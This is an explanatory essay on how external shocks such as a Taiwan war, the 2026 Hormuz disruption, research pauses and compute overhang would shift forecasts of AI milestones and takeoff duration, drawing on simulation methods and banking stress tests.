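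The probabilities of the events themselves are easier to reuse. A 40% chance of severe war within about twenty years corresponds to a hazard rate of 0.026 a year. Adding 0.01 for severe natural pandemics and 0.005 for depressions gives about 0.04 a year, not far below the standard example's 0.05. A forecaster could combine that rate with a separate estimate of how long each kind of shock would last.

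### Lifland's adjustment by judgement

Many forecasters account for outside events less formally, by adjusting a model's output until it looks right. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 forecast, Eli Lifland moved his median for the automation of coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for model errors and data shortages. He moved the 90th percentile much further, from 2062 to 2085.

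His experience with the previous model gives some support for the adjustment. He later judged his own 2030 median for a superhuman coder more accurate than that model's earlier date. When the team rebuilt the model, they found it had not properly accounted for diminishing returns to research and had a bug in how it calculated the speedup from AI. This is a very short track record for correcting model error, and it provides no evidence about how much to add for wars.

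The project's summary of his reasons mentions no outside shocks, though it refers readers to a supplement for the full list of adjustments he considered. Shocks like those in the standard example would add an average of 3.6 years to a run that takes 36 years without interruption, from late 2025 to 2062, so they could account for only a small part of his 23-year adjustment to the 90th percentile.

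A mixture can be used to test what beliefs could produce such numbers. Suppose Lifland kept the model's distribution but added one scenario in which full automation of coding comes only after 2085. His 90th percentile limits that scenario's weight to 10%. At that weight, the new median would be the date by which 56% of the model's original runs had reached full automation. If that date is earlier than his mid-2032 median, he must also have moved some of those runs later.

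Daniel Kokotajlo adjusted his own version of the forecast differently, keeping the median but widening the distribution in both directions, which left a 6% chance that there is still no AGI in 2050. The team acknowledges that the world is more likely to depart dramatically from the model as the extrapolation gets longer. This is a reason to widen the late tail more than the early one, whatever causes the departure.

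Lifland's median for AGI was 2060 in 2021, 2031 in April 2025 and January 2035 in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published in January 2026. He attributes these changes to benchmark results, new or corrected models and discussions with other forecasters, never to an outside shock. In its update for the first quarter of 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and that Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. That would put Lifland's median for automated coding at about the start of 2031.

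Adding a separate war scenario to Lifland's final forecast may count the war twice, because he may already have allowed for one when he added years to the model's output. It is safer to start from the model's output, correct it for model error, and then add the shocks.

### A war over Taiwan

AI forecasts that include a war over Taiwan tend to treat AI as the cause. In AI 2027, for example, China considers an invasion or blockade only because the United States has more computing power. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a conflict could easily begin for other reasons, before leaders on either side take advanced AI seriously. China has long claimed the island and is building invasion barges, and its army reportedly hopes to be ready for a conflict by 2027.

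This possibility mattered less when many forecasters expected a takeoff around 2027, because there was little time for an unrelated war. Lifland's 2035 median leaves much more time. According to the post, a model can reasonably omit such shocks, but forecasters should flag the omission and estimate the risk if it is significant.

The weight for this scenario is uncertain. The economic research firm Continuum Economics, in its *Outlook Overview*, puts the odds of a Chinese attack on Taiwan at 5–10% for 2026–27. If this is a two-year risk with a constant hazard rate, the chance within five years is 12–23%, or 18% at the midpoint. The forum post quotes an older, higher estimate from the prediction market Manifold, which gave a 22% chance of an invasion by the end of 2027. The post's writer thought that figure a little high and had bet against it.

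The delay is even more uncertain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders report that, as of 2023, the Taiwanese company TSMC made all the most advanced AI chips. They argue that even a bloodless takeover could stop production, because TSMC's factories depend on constant supplies, spare parts and technical help from abroad. The forum post cites one estimate that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. It also cites a much worse one, in which world production of microprocessors falls to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

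Those are recovery times for chip production. AI research could continue in the meantime on existing chips, and some new ones could come from Intel and from TSMC's factory in Arizona. Suppose the war starts halfway to a milestone 5 years away, when 2.5 years of work remain. The table shows the delay if research runs at half speed or stops completely until production recovers.

| Time for chip production to recover | Delay with research at half speed | Delay with research stopped |
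|---|---|---|
| 20 months | 10 months | 20 months |
| 15 years | 2.5 years | 15 years |

With a weight of 18% on the war, the mean delay across all runs is under 2 months for the shortest delay in the table and 2.7 years for the longest, an 18-fold difference. Raising the weight from 12% to 23% roughly doubles the mean delay. More precise odds of a war would therefore improve the forecast less than better evidence about how quickly chip production could recover and how much research could continue without new chips.

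The branch also needs sub-branches. China might use a blockade to win concessions, leaving the factories intact and perhaps gaining access to their output. Either government might discover the military value of AI during the war. It could then spend heavily on a secret project, which might bring the milestone forward, or attack the other side's data centres, which would delay the milestone.

AI progress can also change the odds of war. The forum post focuses on a war that starts for reasons unrelated to AI, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect the approach of AGI to provoke one. A forecaster could include both by adding a constant hazard rate for unrelated wars to one that rises with AI capability.

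### How the weights go wrong

The mixture formula requires mutually exclusive scenarios, but people tend to list events that can happen together. Aberdeen Investments gives a 15% probability to a collapse in AI spending that causes an American recession, in a set of scenarios whose probabilities total more than 100%. Its *Global Macro Research* explains that this is deliberate, because several of the shocks could occur within its three-year horizon. These numbers are valid as probabilities of events, but using them as mixture weights would make the probability of eventual arrival exceed one.

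The remedy is to turn the events into mutually exclusive combinations. If the risks from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are treated as independent, there is a 60% chance of no derailing shock, a 35% chance of exactly one and a 5% chance of two or more. If events are closely linked, the forecaster needs to estimate their joint probability directly. In May 2023, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 40% chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2035 and a 45% chance of a blockade. The chance of at least one could be anywhere from 45% to 85%, depending on how likely the two are to occur together.

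Missing scenarios cause the opposite problem. If the probabilities of the listed scenarios add up to 100%, everything else has a probability of zero. A forecaster can avoid this by reserving some weight for a "something else" scenario with a wide range of delays. A 5% reserve hardly affects the median, but it can determine the latest dates in the forecast.

A long list of scenarios can be misleading because small risks add up. If ten independent shocks each have a 5% chance of happening, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. A forecaster who splits "war" into five independent regional wars and gives each a 5% chance may not notice that the total risk of war is now 23%. It helps to estimate the total first and then divide it among the regions.

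People tend to give detailed stories too much weight because they are easy to imagine. In one published scenario, mentioned in the forum post, China blockades Taiwan in 2034 in response to American cyberattacks on its AI projects. The specific date and cause make this story less probable than a blockade at any time and for any reason. If the chance of a blockade is 20% and a quarter of blockades would follow a cyberattack, the story's weight can be at most 5%. The other 15% needs separate scenarios, whose delays may be quite different, since a blockade in 2028 would interrupt much more of the remaining work than one in 2034.

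Fixed weights also cause errors when risk accumulates over time. Suppose half of a smooth model's runs reach the milestone in 4 years and half in 15. At a hazard rate of 0.039 a year, which matches the midpoint of Continuum Economics' range, the war interrupts 14% of the fast runs and 44% of the slow ones, or 29% overall. Applying the 29% to every run would interrupt the right number overall but too few of the slow ones, giving a 15% chance of arrival after year 15 instead of the correct 22%. Forecasters can avoid this error by drawing the date of the war separately in each run and checking whether the milestone has already arrived.

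Even correct weights go out of date. If a milestone is 5 years away and the chance of a war before it is 18%, then after two years of peace and uninterrupted progress, the same hazard rate gives a chance of 11%.

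## How shocks change arrival dates and takeoff durations

To draw shocks separately in each run, a forecaster needs only the smooth model's value of W for that run, where W is the years of undisturbed work before the milestone.

### A simulation recipe

The program keeps two clocks. The first, u, counts operational time, or years of work done. The second, t, counts calendar years.

```
repeat 10,000 times:
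    draw parameters and run the smooth model
    W = years of undisturbed work to the milestone
    u = 0
    t = 0
    repeat:
        gap = random draw, exponential with mean 1/λ
        if u + gap >= W:
            record the arrival date, t + (W - u)
            end this run
        u = u + gap
        t = t + gap + random stall length
```

As in the standard example, no shock begins during a stall, because the program draws the gaps between shocks in operational time (u). For a shock that destroys progress, the program would subtract the loss from u instead of adding a stall to calendar time (t). During a slowdown, both clocks advance, but u runs slower. If the hazard follows the calendar, as it does when it depends on geopolitical tension, the program has to move forward in short steps of t instead of drawing gaps in u.

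Using the same smooth draws with and without shocks ensures that any difference between the two forecasts comes from the shocks. In the standard example, 10,000 runs estimate the 95th percentile to within about 0.1 years and the 99th to within about 0.2. A forecaster can first test the program on that example, where about 78% of runs should arrive at exactly 5 years and the mean arrival time should be 5.5 years.

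### Why the median can hide shocks

The table gives arrival times for four fixed values of W, with the standard example's shocks. The example itself is the 5-year column.

| | 2-year path | 5-year path | 10-year path | 20-year path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one shock | 10% | 22% | 39% | 63% |
| Median arrival (years) | 2.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.8 |
| Mean arrival | 2.2 | 5.5 | 11.0 | 22.0 |
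| 90th percentile | 2.0 | 6.8 | 13.5 | 25.8 |
| 95th percentile | 3.4 | 8.4 | 15.2 | 27.8 |

In the standard example, the median run has no shock, so the median stays at 5 years however long the stalls last. If stalls averaged 20 years instead of 2, the mean would rise to 10 years and the median would still be 5. At this hazard rate, shocks change the median only when the fixed path is longer than 13.9 years, because more than half of runs then have a shock.

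Adding shocks can also leave the 90th percentile unchanged, as it does on the 2-year path. A forecaster who publishes a median and an 80% range for a milestone that close could therefore add wars and supply failures to the model without changing any published number.

Longer paths have longer delays because they are exposed to shocks for more years. In this example, the average delay is a tenth of W, or about 10 weeks on the 2-year path and 2 years on the 20-year path.

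### Adding shocks to an uncertain forecast

W is uncertain in real forecasts. Suppose it follows a lognormal distribution (its logarithm follows a bell curve) with a median of 5 years and an 80% range from 1.25 to 20 years. Lifland's range for the automation of coding, from 2027 to 2085, is even wider.

| | Smooth model | With shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile (years) | 1.25 | 1.3 |
| Median | 5.0 | 5.4 |
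| 90th percentile | 20.0 | 22.2 |
| 95th percentile | 29.6 | 32.9 |
| Mean | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| Chance of arrival within 10 years | 74% | 71% |

The median now moves, because delays push some of the faster runs past year 5. The early end of the forecast hardly changes, while the 90th percentile moves by more than two years. At least one shock occurs in 29% of runs, compared with 22% for a fixed 5-year path, because the long paths raise the average.

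Shocks widen the 80% range by about 12%, so uncertainty about the parameters still accounts for most of the spread. The variance rises by 41, from 179 to 220. For a path of a given length, random variation in the number and length of stalls contributes only about 4 of that increase. The rest arises because longer paths have longer delays on average, which magnifies the uncertainty already in the smooth model.

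For a forecast this wide, better evidence about research returns or compute growth would help more than better estimates of the probability of war. Shocks account for a larger share of the remaining spread as forecasters learn the parameters, and would account for all of it if forecasters knew that W was exactly 5 years.

### Shocks before and during a takeoff

Takeoff duration needs a separate calculation from arrival dates because it is the time between two milestones. A stall before the first milestone delays the start of the takeoff but, if nothing else changes, doesn't change its length. A stall between the two milestones lengthens the takeoff.

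A slowdown can both delay a takeoff and lengthen it. Suppose progress falls to half speed for two years when six months of work, at normal speed, remain before the takeoff. That work then takes a year, so the takeoff starts six months late. The second year of the slowdown covers the first six months of takeoff work, so the takeoff lasts six months longer.

At 0.05 shocks a year, a one-year takeoff has a 5% chance of an interruption and a ten-year takeoff has a 39% chance. For Davidson's takeoff durations, the chance is 13% at the median of 2.9 years, 46% at the 90th percentile of 12.5 years and 75% at the 99th percentile of 28 years. Shocks therefore add little to a forecast of a very fast takeoff but a good deal to a forecast of a slow one. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 forecast, Lifland gave a 30% chance that the step from automated coding to superintelligence takes less than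 a year and a 60% chance that it takes less than three. The remaining 40% covers takeoffs of three years or more, which each have at least a 14% chance of an interruption.

The total risk of a shock in a run also depends on whether runs that take longer to reach the takeoff also have slower takeoffs. In the AI Futures Model they usually do, because some parameters affect research speed both before and after coding is automated. Suppose half of runs need 3 years of work to reach the takeoff and half need 10, and that takeoffs last either 1 year or 5. If the 10-year runs have the 5-year takeoffs, the chance of a shock before the takeoff ends is 53% for them and 18% for the others. If the 10-year runs have the 1-year takeoffs instead, the chance is 42% for them and 33% for the others.

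Kokotajlo suspects that a takeoff that starts late will be extremely fast, because so much compute will have accumulated by then. If he is right, a shock that delays the start of a takeoff could also shorten it.

### Compute that piles up during a delay

People call this accumulated capacity a compute overhang, or hardware overhang. It comes up mostly in debates about pausing AI development. *AI pause will likely backfire*, for example, argues that a pause would make a fast takeoff more likely. Any shock that stops research but leaves chip factories running could have the same effect.

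After a pause, laboratories might catch up fully, or they might resume at their old rate, as in the standard example. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* predicts an outcome between the two.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives an exact formula for one intermediate case. Gan models a takeoff from automated coding to AI that surpasses top human experts, which lasts 18 months at full speed. Compute doubles every six months whether or not laboratories are using it for research, and quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research. If a pause of δ months begins in month z, the takeoff ends in month T, where

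2^(T/12) = 2^(18/12) + 2^(z/12) × (2^(δ/12) − 1)

A 12-month pause at the start gives a T of 23.2 months. The laboratory resumes with four times as much compute and finishes in about 11 months instead of 18, so the total delay is about 5 months. Operational time alone would imply a delay of 12 months.

A later pause leaves less remaining work in which to make up the lost time. In the same calibration, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) finds that the first half of the capability gains takes about 15 months and the second half about 3. A 12-month pause starting in month 15 therefore delays the end by 10.6 months.

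The effect of a pause on takeoff duration depends on whether it comes before or after the first milestone. A 12-month pause just before that milestone shortens the takeoff from 18 months to 11. The same pause just after it lengthens the takeoff to 23 months, including the 12 months without progress.

The last term in the formula is always positive, so in this model a pause never brings the final milestone forward. That agrees with *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, which warns against assuming that a rebound, a second-order effect, outweighs the pause itself. (That essay is about the effect on safety research, not on dates.)

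Gan's growth rate is an assumption, though not an outlandish one. A reader commenting on *Against “argument from overhang risk”* estimates that after a three-year pause the same money would buy 64 times as much compute, which is also what doubling every six months would give. But the commenter assumes that chipmakers would release three new generations of chips in those three years, each four times as good as the last, even while their biggest customers couldn't use them fully.

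### The case against a strong rebound

Complete catch-up has little historical support. For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress for a pause with an outside cause, followed by rapid growth back to the old trend. He found no good example.

The land speed record came closest to an overhang. Progress stopped in 1939, when World War II diverted industry to other uses, and did not properly resume until 1963. By then engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, and drivers who put them in cars broke the record repeatedly over two years. Even so, the record did not quite return to its old trend, and another pause followed. Optical cables fit the expected pattern better, but their progress paused because the next generation needed three design changes at once, not because of an outside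 shock. A comment on *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* suggests the US Navy between the world wars as a possible partial case, but not the navies of the other great powers.

Heninger suggests several reasons why catch-up is rare. Governments seldom lift a restriction completely. For example, scientists ended their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments within about a year but replaced it with strict guidelines. Investors and skilled staff leave a field that looks blocked, and the staff return slowly. AI also accounts for much of the demand for advanced chips, so a long halt in AI would probably slow chip development too, whereas car racing was never a large enough customer to affect jet engines.

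There are also limits on how fast a laboratory could use a sudden abundance of compute. AI Impacts points out that a very large training run goes better if the laboratory has recently completed one a tenth as large. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between starting a project and deploying the result. After a stall, a laboratory that wanted a much larger cluster might wait a long time for it, unless other customers had already built the data centres.

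The historical search covered several hundred graphs, but few of those technologies had a clear pause with an outside cause, so the search is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes how quickly the web spread once millions of people already had computers and modems. No outside shock had been holding the web back, so this example shows that stored-up inputs can speed adoption, but not that a technology recovers from an interruption.

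A takeoff could also have spare compute even without a delay. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from If Anyone Builds It, notes that once training ends, the hardware used to train an AI can run many fast copies of it. The smooth model should already include that effect, so a modeller who adds it after a shock would count it twice.

The kind of shock probably matters more than the general argument. A short legal pause on training would leave chip factories running, so in the simulation compute should follow calendar time while software follows operational time. A war that closes the factories would stop the supply of new chips. If better algorithms depend on experimental compute, as Whitfill and colleagues hold, software would slow down too. A collapse in investment would reduce both compute and software progress, leaving few resources for catching up. Where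 it is unclear whether compute would keep growing during the shock, running the simulation both ways gives a range. For a 12-month stall just before Gan's takeoff, that range is 11 to 18 months.

### Shocks that end progress for good

Some shocks might prevent the milestone permanently, such as a war that destroyed industrial civilisation or a ban that no government ever lifted. Let d be the annual hazard rate of such a derailment while work is under way. The chance of surviving W years of work is e^(−dW), so

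P(milestone ever arrives) = average of e^(−dW) over all runs

With d set to 0.01 for illustration, the chance of avoiding derailment is 95% for a 5-year path, 82% for a 20-year path, and 92% for the lognormal forecast. If derailment can also happen during a stall, calendar time T replaces W in the formula, which lowers the 5-year figure only slightly.

The mean arrival date is no longer defined, because 8% of runs have no arrival date. Percentiles can still be calculated if the forecaster counts those runs as later than every date. In the lognormal forecast with stalls, adding derailment raises the median only from 5.4 to 5.6 years, but the 90th percentile from 22 to 39 years. There is no 95th percentile, because more than 5% of runs have no arrival date.

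Averaging only the runs that arrive would make a new danger look like faster progress. Their mean arrival time is 8.5 years, compared with 9.9 years without derailment, because derailment removes more of the slow runs than the fast ones. A cutoff date such as Davidson's has a similar effect, so any table of takeoff durations should report the share of excluded runs.

Permanent derailment is hard to distinguish from a very long stall using data, especially if stall lengths have a heavy tail. The distinction doesn't matter for a forecast that ends in 2100, because a derailment and a stall that lasts past 2100 both count as no arrival.

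### Updating after quiet years

If 3 years of a 5-year path pass without a shock, 2 years of work remain and the chance of a shock before the milestone falls from 22% to 10%. Measured from the original start, the mean arrival falls from 5.5 years to 5.2, and the 95th percentile from 8.4 to 6.4. These changes come only from having less work left, before any update to the estimated hazard rate.

To learn about the rate, a forecaster can treat prior knowledge as a record of k shocks in Y years. After q further years without a shock, the estimated rate is

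k / (Y + q)

A forecaster whose evidence is equivalent to one shock in 20 years would lower the estimated annual rate from 0.05 to 0.04 after five quiet years, while a forecaster with the equivalent of five shocks in a century would lower it only to 0.048. Quiet years should therefore reduce the estimate slowly, and hardly at all if it rests on a long historical record. This calculation assumes that the underlying danger has not changed, so it would be a mistake to lower the rate while international tension was clearly rising.

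Years lost to a shock provide less evidence about the smooth model than ordinary years do. Suppose a milestone has not arrived after 7 calendar years, including a 2-year stall. Only 5 years of work have been done, so the forecaster should discard the runs with W below 5, not those with W below 7. The median time left in the lognormal forecast is then 5.4 years. Ignoring the stall would give 6.0 years, because the forecaster would mistake the stall for evidence that the milestone is harder to reach.

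### Scoring a forecast after a shock

A forecast of "5 years if there is no major war" can't be scored as right or wrong once a war begins. The simplest rule is to void it and score only the forecasts whose condition held. But this biases the results, because slower paths leave more time for a shock to occur and so are more likely to be excluded.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives equal chances to a 3-year and a 10-year path. The standard shocks void 14% of cases on the short path and 39% on the long one. Of the remaining cases, 59% follow the 3-year path, compared with the 50% forecast, so the forecaster appears too pessimistic about how soon arrival will come despite having made no mistake.

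A fairer rule uses only the evidence from before the shock. If the war starts after three years of undisturbed work, the judge scores the probability that the forecaster gave to the milestone not arriving within three years. Medical researchers do the same with patients who leave a trial early. Another option is to score the arrival date in operational time, so that a milestone reached in year 7 after a two-year stall counts as taking five years. Forecasters would have to agree in advance on how to measure lost work, because otherwise people could blame any missed date on a disruption.

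The probability of the shock needs a separate score. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened, makes this easy. If no shock occurs and the milestone arrives by the stated date, the score for the whole forecast is

log P(no shock) + log P(arrival by that date, given no shock)

The two terms separate skill at judging geopolitical risk from skill at modelling AI research. A single case is weak evidence of skill at judging geopolitical risk. If one forecaster gives a 22% chance of a shock within five years and another gives 10%, five years without a shock favours the 10% forecast by a factor of only about 1.15, and a shock favours the 22% forecast by a factor of 2.2.

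A conditional forecast should specify how large a disruption would void it. Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast assumed no voluntary slowdown, so on a literal reading OpenAI's two-week training pause in 2026 voids it. With a threshold, such as three months of lost work across the leading laboratories, the forecast could still be scored after a short pause, and the forecasters would not have to predict a war.

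## Stress tests and reverse stress tests

Severe financial crises are too rare for anyone to estimate their frequency well, so bank supervisors face much the same problem as takeoff forecasters. Supervisors address it with stress tests, in which they choose a severe but plausible event and work out the damage step by step. The result is conditional on the event, so they don't have to estimate how likely it is.

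### The Federal Reserve's 2026 test

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, tests the largest banks every year. Its *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* gives paths for 28 economic variables from early 2026 to early 2029. In the "severely adverse" scenario, investors suddenly become unwilling to take risks. Share prices fall by about 58% in three quarters, and unemployment rises from 4.5% to 10%. House prices fall by 30% and commercial property prices by 39%.

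The Federal Reserve (2026) then runs these paths through models that also use each bank's own data. Higher unemployment, for example, means that more people miss their credit card payments. The losses use up the bank's income and then its capital, which is mostly money from shareholders and past profits. Roughly,

capital ratio = (capital + income − losses − payouts to shareholders) / risk-weighted assets

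where a risky loan counts for more than a safe one. In June 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) reported that the 32 banks would together lose nearly $708 billion. Their combined ratio would fall from 12.8% to 11.2%, still far above the required 4.5%. The Federal Reserve's announcement attributes about $200 billion of the losses to credit cards and $160 billion to business loans.

A takeoff forecaster could follow the same steps by estimating how a shock would change the supply of chips, money and staff, how that would change the speed of research, and how that would change the forecast date.

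A scenario's severity is hard to judge without probabilities. Output falls by 4.6% in the 2026 scenario, compared with 7.8% in the 2025 one, but share prices fall by 58% instead of 50%. The Federal Reserve calls the two tests similar in severity, although the 2026 one might be more severe for a bank that depends on trading.

A single scenario also covers only one kind of trouble. In early February, the Federal Reserve settled on a 2026 scenario in which consumer prices fall in every foreign region. At the end of that month, a war with Iran began and pushed energy prices up. From 2027, banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks each year, and the more damaging one will count.

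### The record of bank stress tests

Stress tests gave little warning of the 2008 financial crisis. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, concluded in 2009 that banks had mostly tested mild, short shocks and had underestimated how many things would go wrong at once. In August 2008, the International Monetary Fund reported that stress tests suggested Iceland's banking system was resilient, but the country's three largest banks collapsed that October.

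The American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept passing their regulator's stress test until shortly before the government took control of them in September 2008. Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen found in 2015 that the test had two main faults. The regulator had never updated the equations that predicted mortgage defaults from the scenario, and its scenario for house prices was too mild.

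Forecasters could easily repeat the first fault with AI. For example, they might never update their estimate of how strongly research depends on compute, even as AI systems take over the research.

Defenders of stress tests reply that better tests have worked. In spring 2009, American supervisors tested 19 large banks, published the results for each, and told ten of them to raise about $75 billion in total. Confidence in the banks recovered, though the government had also promised to provide any capital that private investors would not. European supervisors did worse a year later. Ireland's two largest banks passed in July 2010, but by November the country needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks.

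The quality of the American stress tests is still disputed. In September 2026, the Federal Reserve finalised rules that invite public comment on its scenarios and major changes to its models. TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* reports that Fed governor Michael Barr opposed the decision because he thought it would significantly weaken the test.

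Claudio Borio, Mathias Drehmann and Kostas Tsatsaronis argued in 2012 that stress tests are poor at finding weaknesses in calm times but can be quite effective for managing a crisis that has already begun. This fits the record above fairly well, and it suggests that a stress test of AI progress will be most reliable once a disruption is under way and its main features are known.

### Nine months of disruption in the Strait of Hormuz

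Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) is a stress test, although it does not use the term. It appeared on 10 April, about six weeks after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran and most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz stopped. It assumes that the strait stays closed for many more months and follows the consequences for AI compute.

The most important link is electricity for chip factories. About a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas normally passes through the strait, and gas prices in Europe and Asia had risen by about 70%. Taiwan gets 30–40% of its electricity from gas, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. But TSMC's electricity cost only about $3 billion in 2024, under 3% of its revenue, and its operating margin is above 50%. Epoch AI concludes that power prices would have to rise well over tenfold to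 threaten production. On these figures, a nearly 18-fold rise would wipe out TSMC's operating profit.

A shortage could also lead governments to ration power, in which case the price would matter less. Epoch AI expects Taiwan and South Korea to cut power to other businesses before chip factories, and thinks the United States might help keep Taiwan supplied with gas.

Existing data centres would probably keep running too. By one estimate cited by Epoch AI, an Nvidia H100 chip uses about $1,000 of electricity a year and rents for more than $15,000. Planned data centres in Europe and Asia are more exposed, because a 10–20% increase in total costs could be enough to cancel some of them. American data centres are largely protected. The country's gas export terminals were already full before the war, so foreign buyers could not bid up the price of American gas.

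Chip factories also need helium to cool silicon wafers, and the Gulf supplies about a third of the world's helium. Epoch AI expected chipmakers to outbid other users. It thought the greatest risk was to investment from the Gulf states, but estimated this at tens of billions of dollars a year, compared with total AI infrastructure spending that might soon exceed $1 trillion.

Epoch AI concluded that a long closure probably wouldn't derail the growth of AI compute unless the war escalated dramatically. The writer admitted having no expertise in war, oil or gas, and warned that the analysis might soon be out of date.

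The disruption in the Strait of Hormuz has lasted. Iran lifted its blockade in June but declared the strait shut again within days, according to MarineLink's *Qatari LNG Carriers Re-Enter Hormuz as Traffic Through Strait Slumps* (2026). Khaleej Times' *Is Strait of Hormuz open today?* (2026) reports about 32 crossings a day with American help in late November, compared with an average of 138 vessels a day in 2025. The November count omits some ships that cross without help. Qatar's gas exports have recovered to about half their prewar volume, according to The National's *Qatar LNG exports hit highest level since war began* (2026).

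Soha's *Qatar báo tin vui lớn đến cả thế giới* reports that gas prices in Asia and Europe have risen further, to about double their prewar level. Because Epoch AI laid out each step, anyone can redo its calculation with the new price. If electricity prices had also doubled, TSMC's power bill would still be less than 6% of its 2024 revenue.

Helium has been a bigger problem. CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* reports that spot prices had tripled by October. Epoch AI discussed South Korea's reserves but missed how much Taiwan depended on Qatar. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) puts Qatar's share of Taiwan's rare-gas imports at nearly 88% in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier.

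Even so, buyers found other supplies. *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026) reports that the United States had become the main source of helium and similar gases for all three by July. In Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (November 2026), a chemistry professor said she had heard of no company shutting down its plants. The South Korean memory-chip maker SK Hynix had said earlier in the year that the shortage would almost certainly not affect it. But Polar Semiconductor, an American chipmaker, reported that one of its three helium suppliers was restricting deliveries.

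Epoch AI's conclusion about chip factories has therefore held up for more than seven months. The evidence is thin, because companies have good reason to reassure their customers and an outside expert might not hear about a small cut in output. None of the evidence concerns Gulf investment, which Epoch AI considered the most exposed link.

The helium shortage may also continue after the war, because Iranian missiles damaged the complex that produces Qatar's helium, and the state energy company expects repairs to take three to five years. A consultant quoted in Marketplace's *Helium is back on the U.S. list of 'critical materials'* (2026) thinks the shortage would end almost immediately if the strait reopened, which seems optimistic.

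Epoch AI didn't estimate a delay in months. The longest estimate for repairs is five years. If the crisis slowed AI progress by a tenth for that long, the milestone in the standard example, which is 5 years away, would arrive about six months late.

### Working backwards from a late arrival

An ordinary stress test covers only the events that someone thought to include. In a reverse stress test, the analyst starts from failure and searches for whatever could cause it. The Basel Committee recommended the method in 2009, and Britain's financial regulator announced rules that year requiring many firms to use it. Under the British rules, a firm has failed once its business plan is no longer viable, for example because lenders and customers have lost confidence in the firm. This can happen well before the firm runs out of capital.

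In the standard example, suppose failure means that the milestone arrives more than 10 years from now. Reaching it takes 5 years of undisturbed work, so failure requires losing more than 5 years of progress over the next 10 years, which means an average speed below half of normal.

A disruption that slows progress to a constant fraction s of normal speed must last longer than 5 / (1 − s) years. It must also begin early enough for that much time to pass before year 10.

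| Speed during the disruption | Must last longer than | Must begin before |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (complete stall) | 5 years | Year 5 |
| 25% | 6.7 years | Year 3.3 |
| 40% | 8.3 years | Year 1.7 |
| 50% or more | Not enough alone | – |

Shocks can also combine. A two-year stall would be enough if speed stayed below 62.5% for the other eight years.

The next step is to find events that could cause such a loss. The table lists four candidates and compares each with past events or published estimates.

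| What fails | What it would take | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to do AI research | A worldwide ban that everyone obeys for over 5 years | The training pauses in the summer of 2026 lasted weeks |
| Production of AI chips | A complete halt of 5 to 6 years | Estimates of the time to recover from losing TSMC range from 20 months to 15 years |
| Existing compute | Destruction of more than 99% of it | No precedent |
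| Investment in AI | Speed below 17% of normal for six years | The first AI winter lasted about six years, but progress probably did not slow that much |

The estimate for chip production assumes that compute normally grows 2.6-fold a year and algorithms improve 3.5-fold, as in the earlier examples. It also assumes that compute is the only research input, existing chips don't wear out, and the milestone is a fixed level of effective compute. Under these assumptions, a halt that begins immediately must last just over 5 years. One that begins after four years must last almost 6, because by then little work remains and laboratories can do much of it by improving software on their existing chips.

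The estimate for existing compute assumes that growth resumes at 2.6-fold a year from the lower level, and that AI progress is delayed by as many years as compute is.

By this measure, the Hormuz crisis is far too small to cause failure. Even if it had stopped all AI progress, its first nine months would account for only 0.75 of the 5 years.

A reverse test can help planners choose precautions without knowing the odds. For example, building chip factories in several countries would make a long halt in production less likely but would do nothing about a worldwide ban. But the list of causes does not show how likely a late arrival is. In the standard example, 2.4% of runs arrive after year 10, a figure that comes entirely from the assumed rate and length of stalls. The list may also be incomplete, since the analyst has to think of the causes.

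The choice of failure also matters, because someone preparing safety measures may worry more about an early arrival. If preparing takes 2 years, they would search for events that could fit 5 years of work into less than 2, which would require the work to average more than 2.5 times its normal speed. A major breakthrough or a sudden government programme might do this, but none of the failures in the table would.

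### Stories that combine shocks

A loss of five years is easier to imagine if several shocks happen together. Forecasters sometimes use stories to work out how one shock would worsen another. *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, a forum post written in response to AI 2027, keeps most of that scenario's technical assumptions but changes the politics.

In the story, a trade war in 2025 grows into a second Great Depression. Many AI companies close, and the United States loses most of its supply of Taiwanese chips. American politicians therefore care less about Taiwan and do not intervene when China invades in late 2026. TSMC's engineers destroy their plant to keep China from taking it. The depression has already disrupted plans for replacement factories, which will now take more than four years to build. By the end of 2027, AI roughly triples the speed of research, but the leading companies cannot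 get much more compute, and progress becomes very slow.

The links between the shocks are the most useful part of this story. The depression makes the invasion more likely and the recovery slower, so a forecaster who modelled the two shocks separately would underestimate the delay. A reverse test can also check whether the delay is long enough. Four years without new chips would not push the standard example past year 10, so the story would need a longer rebuilding period or further damage from the depression.

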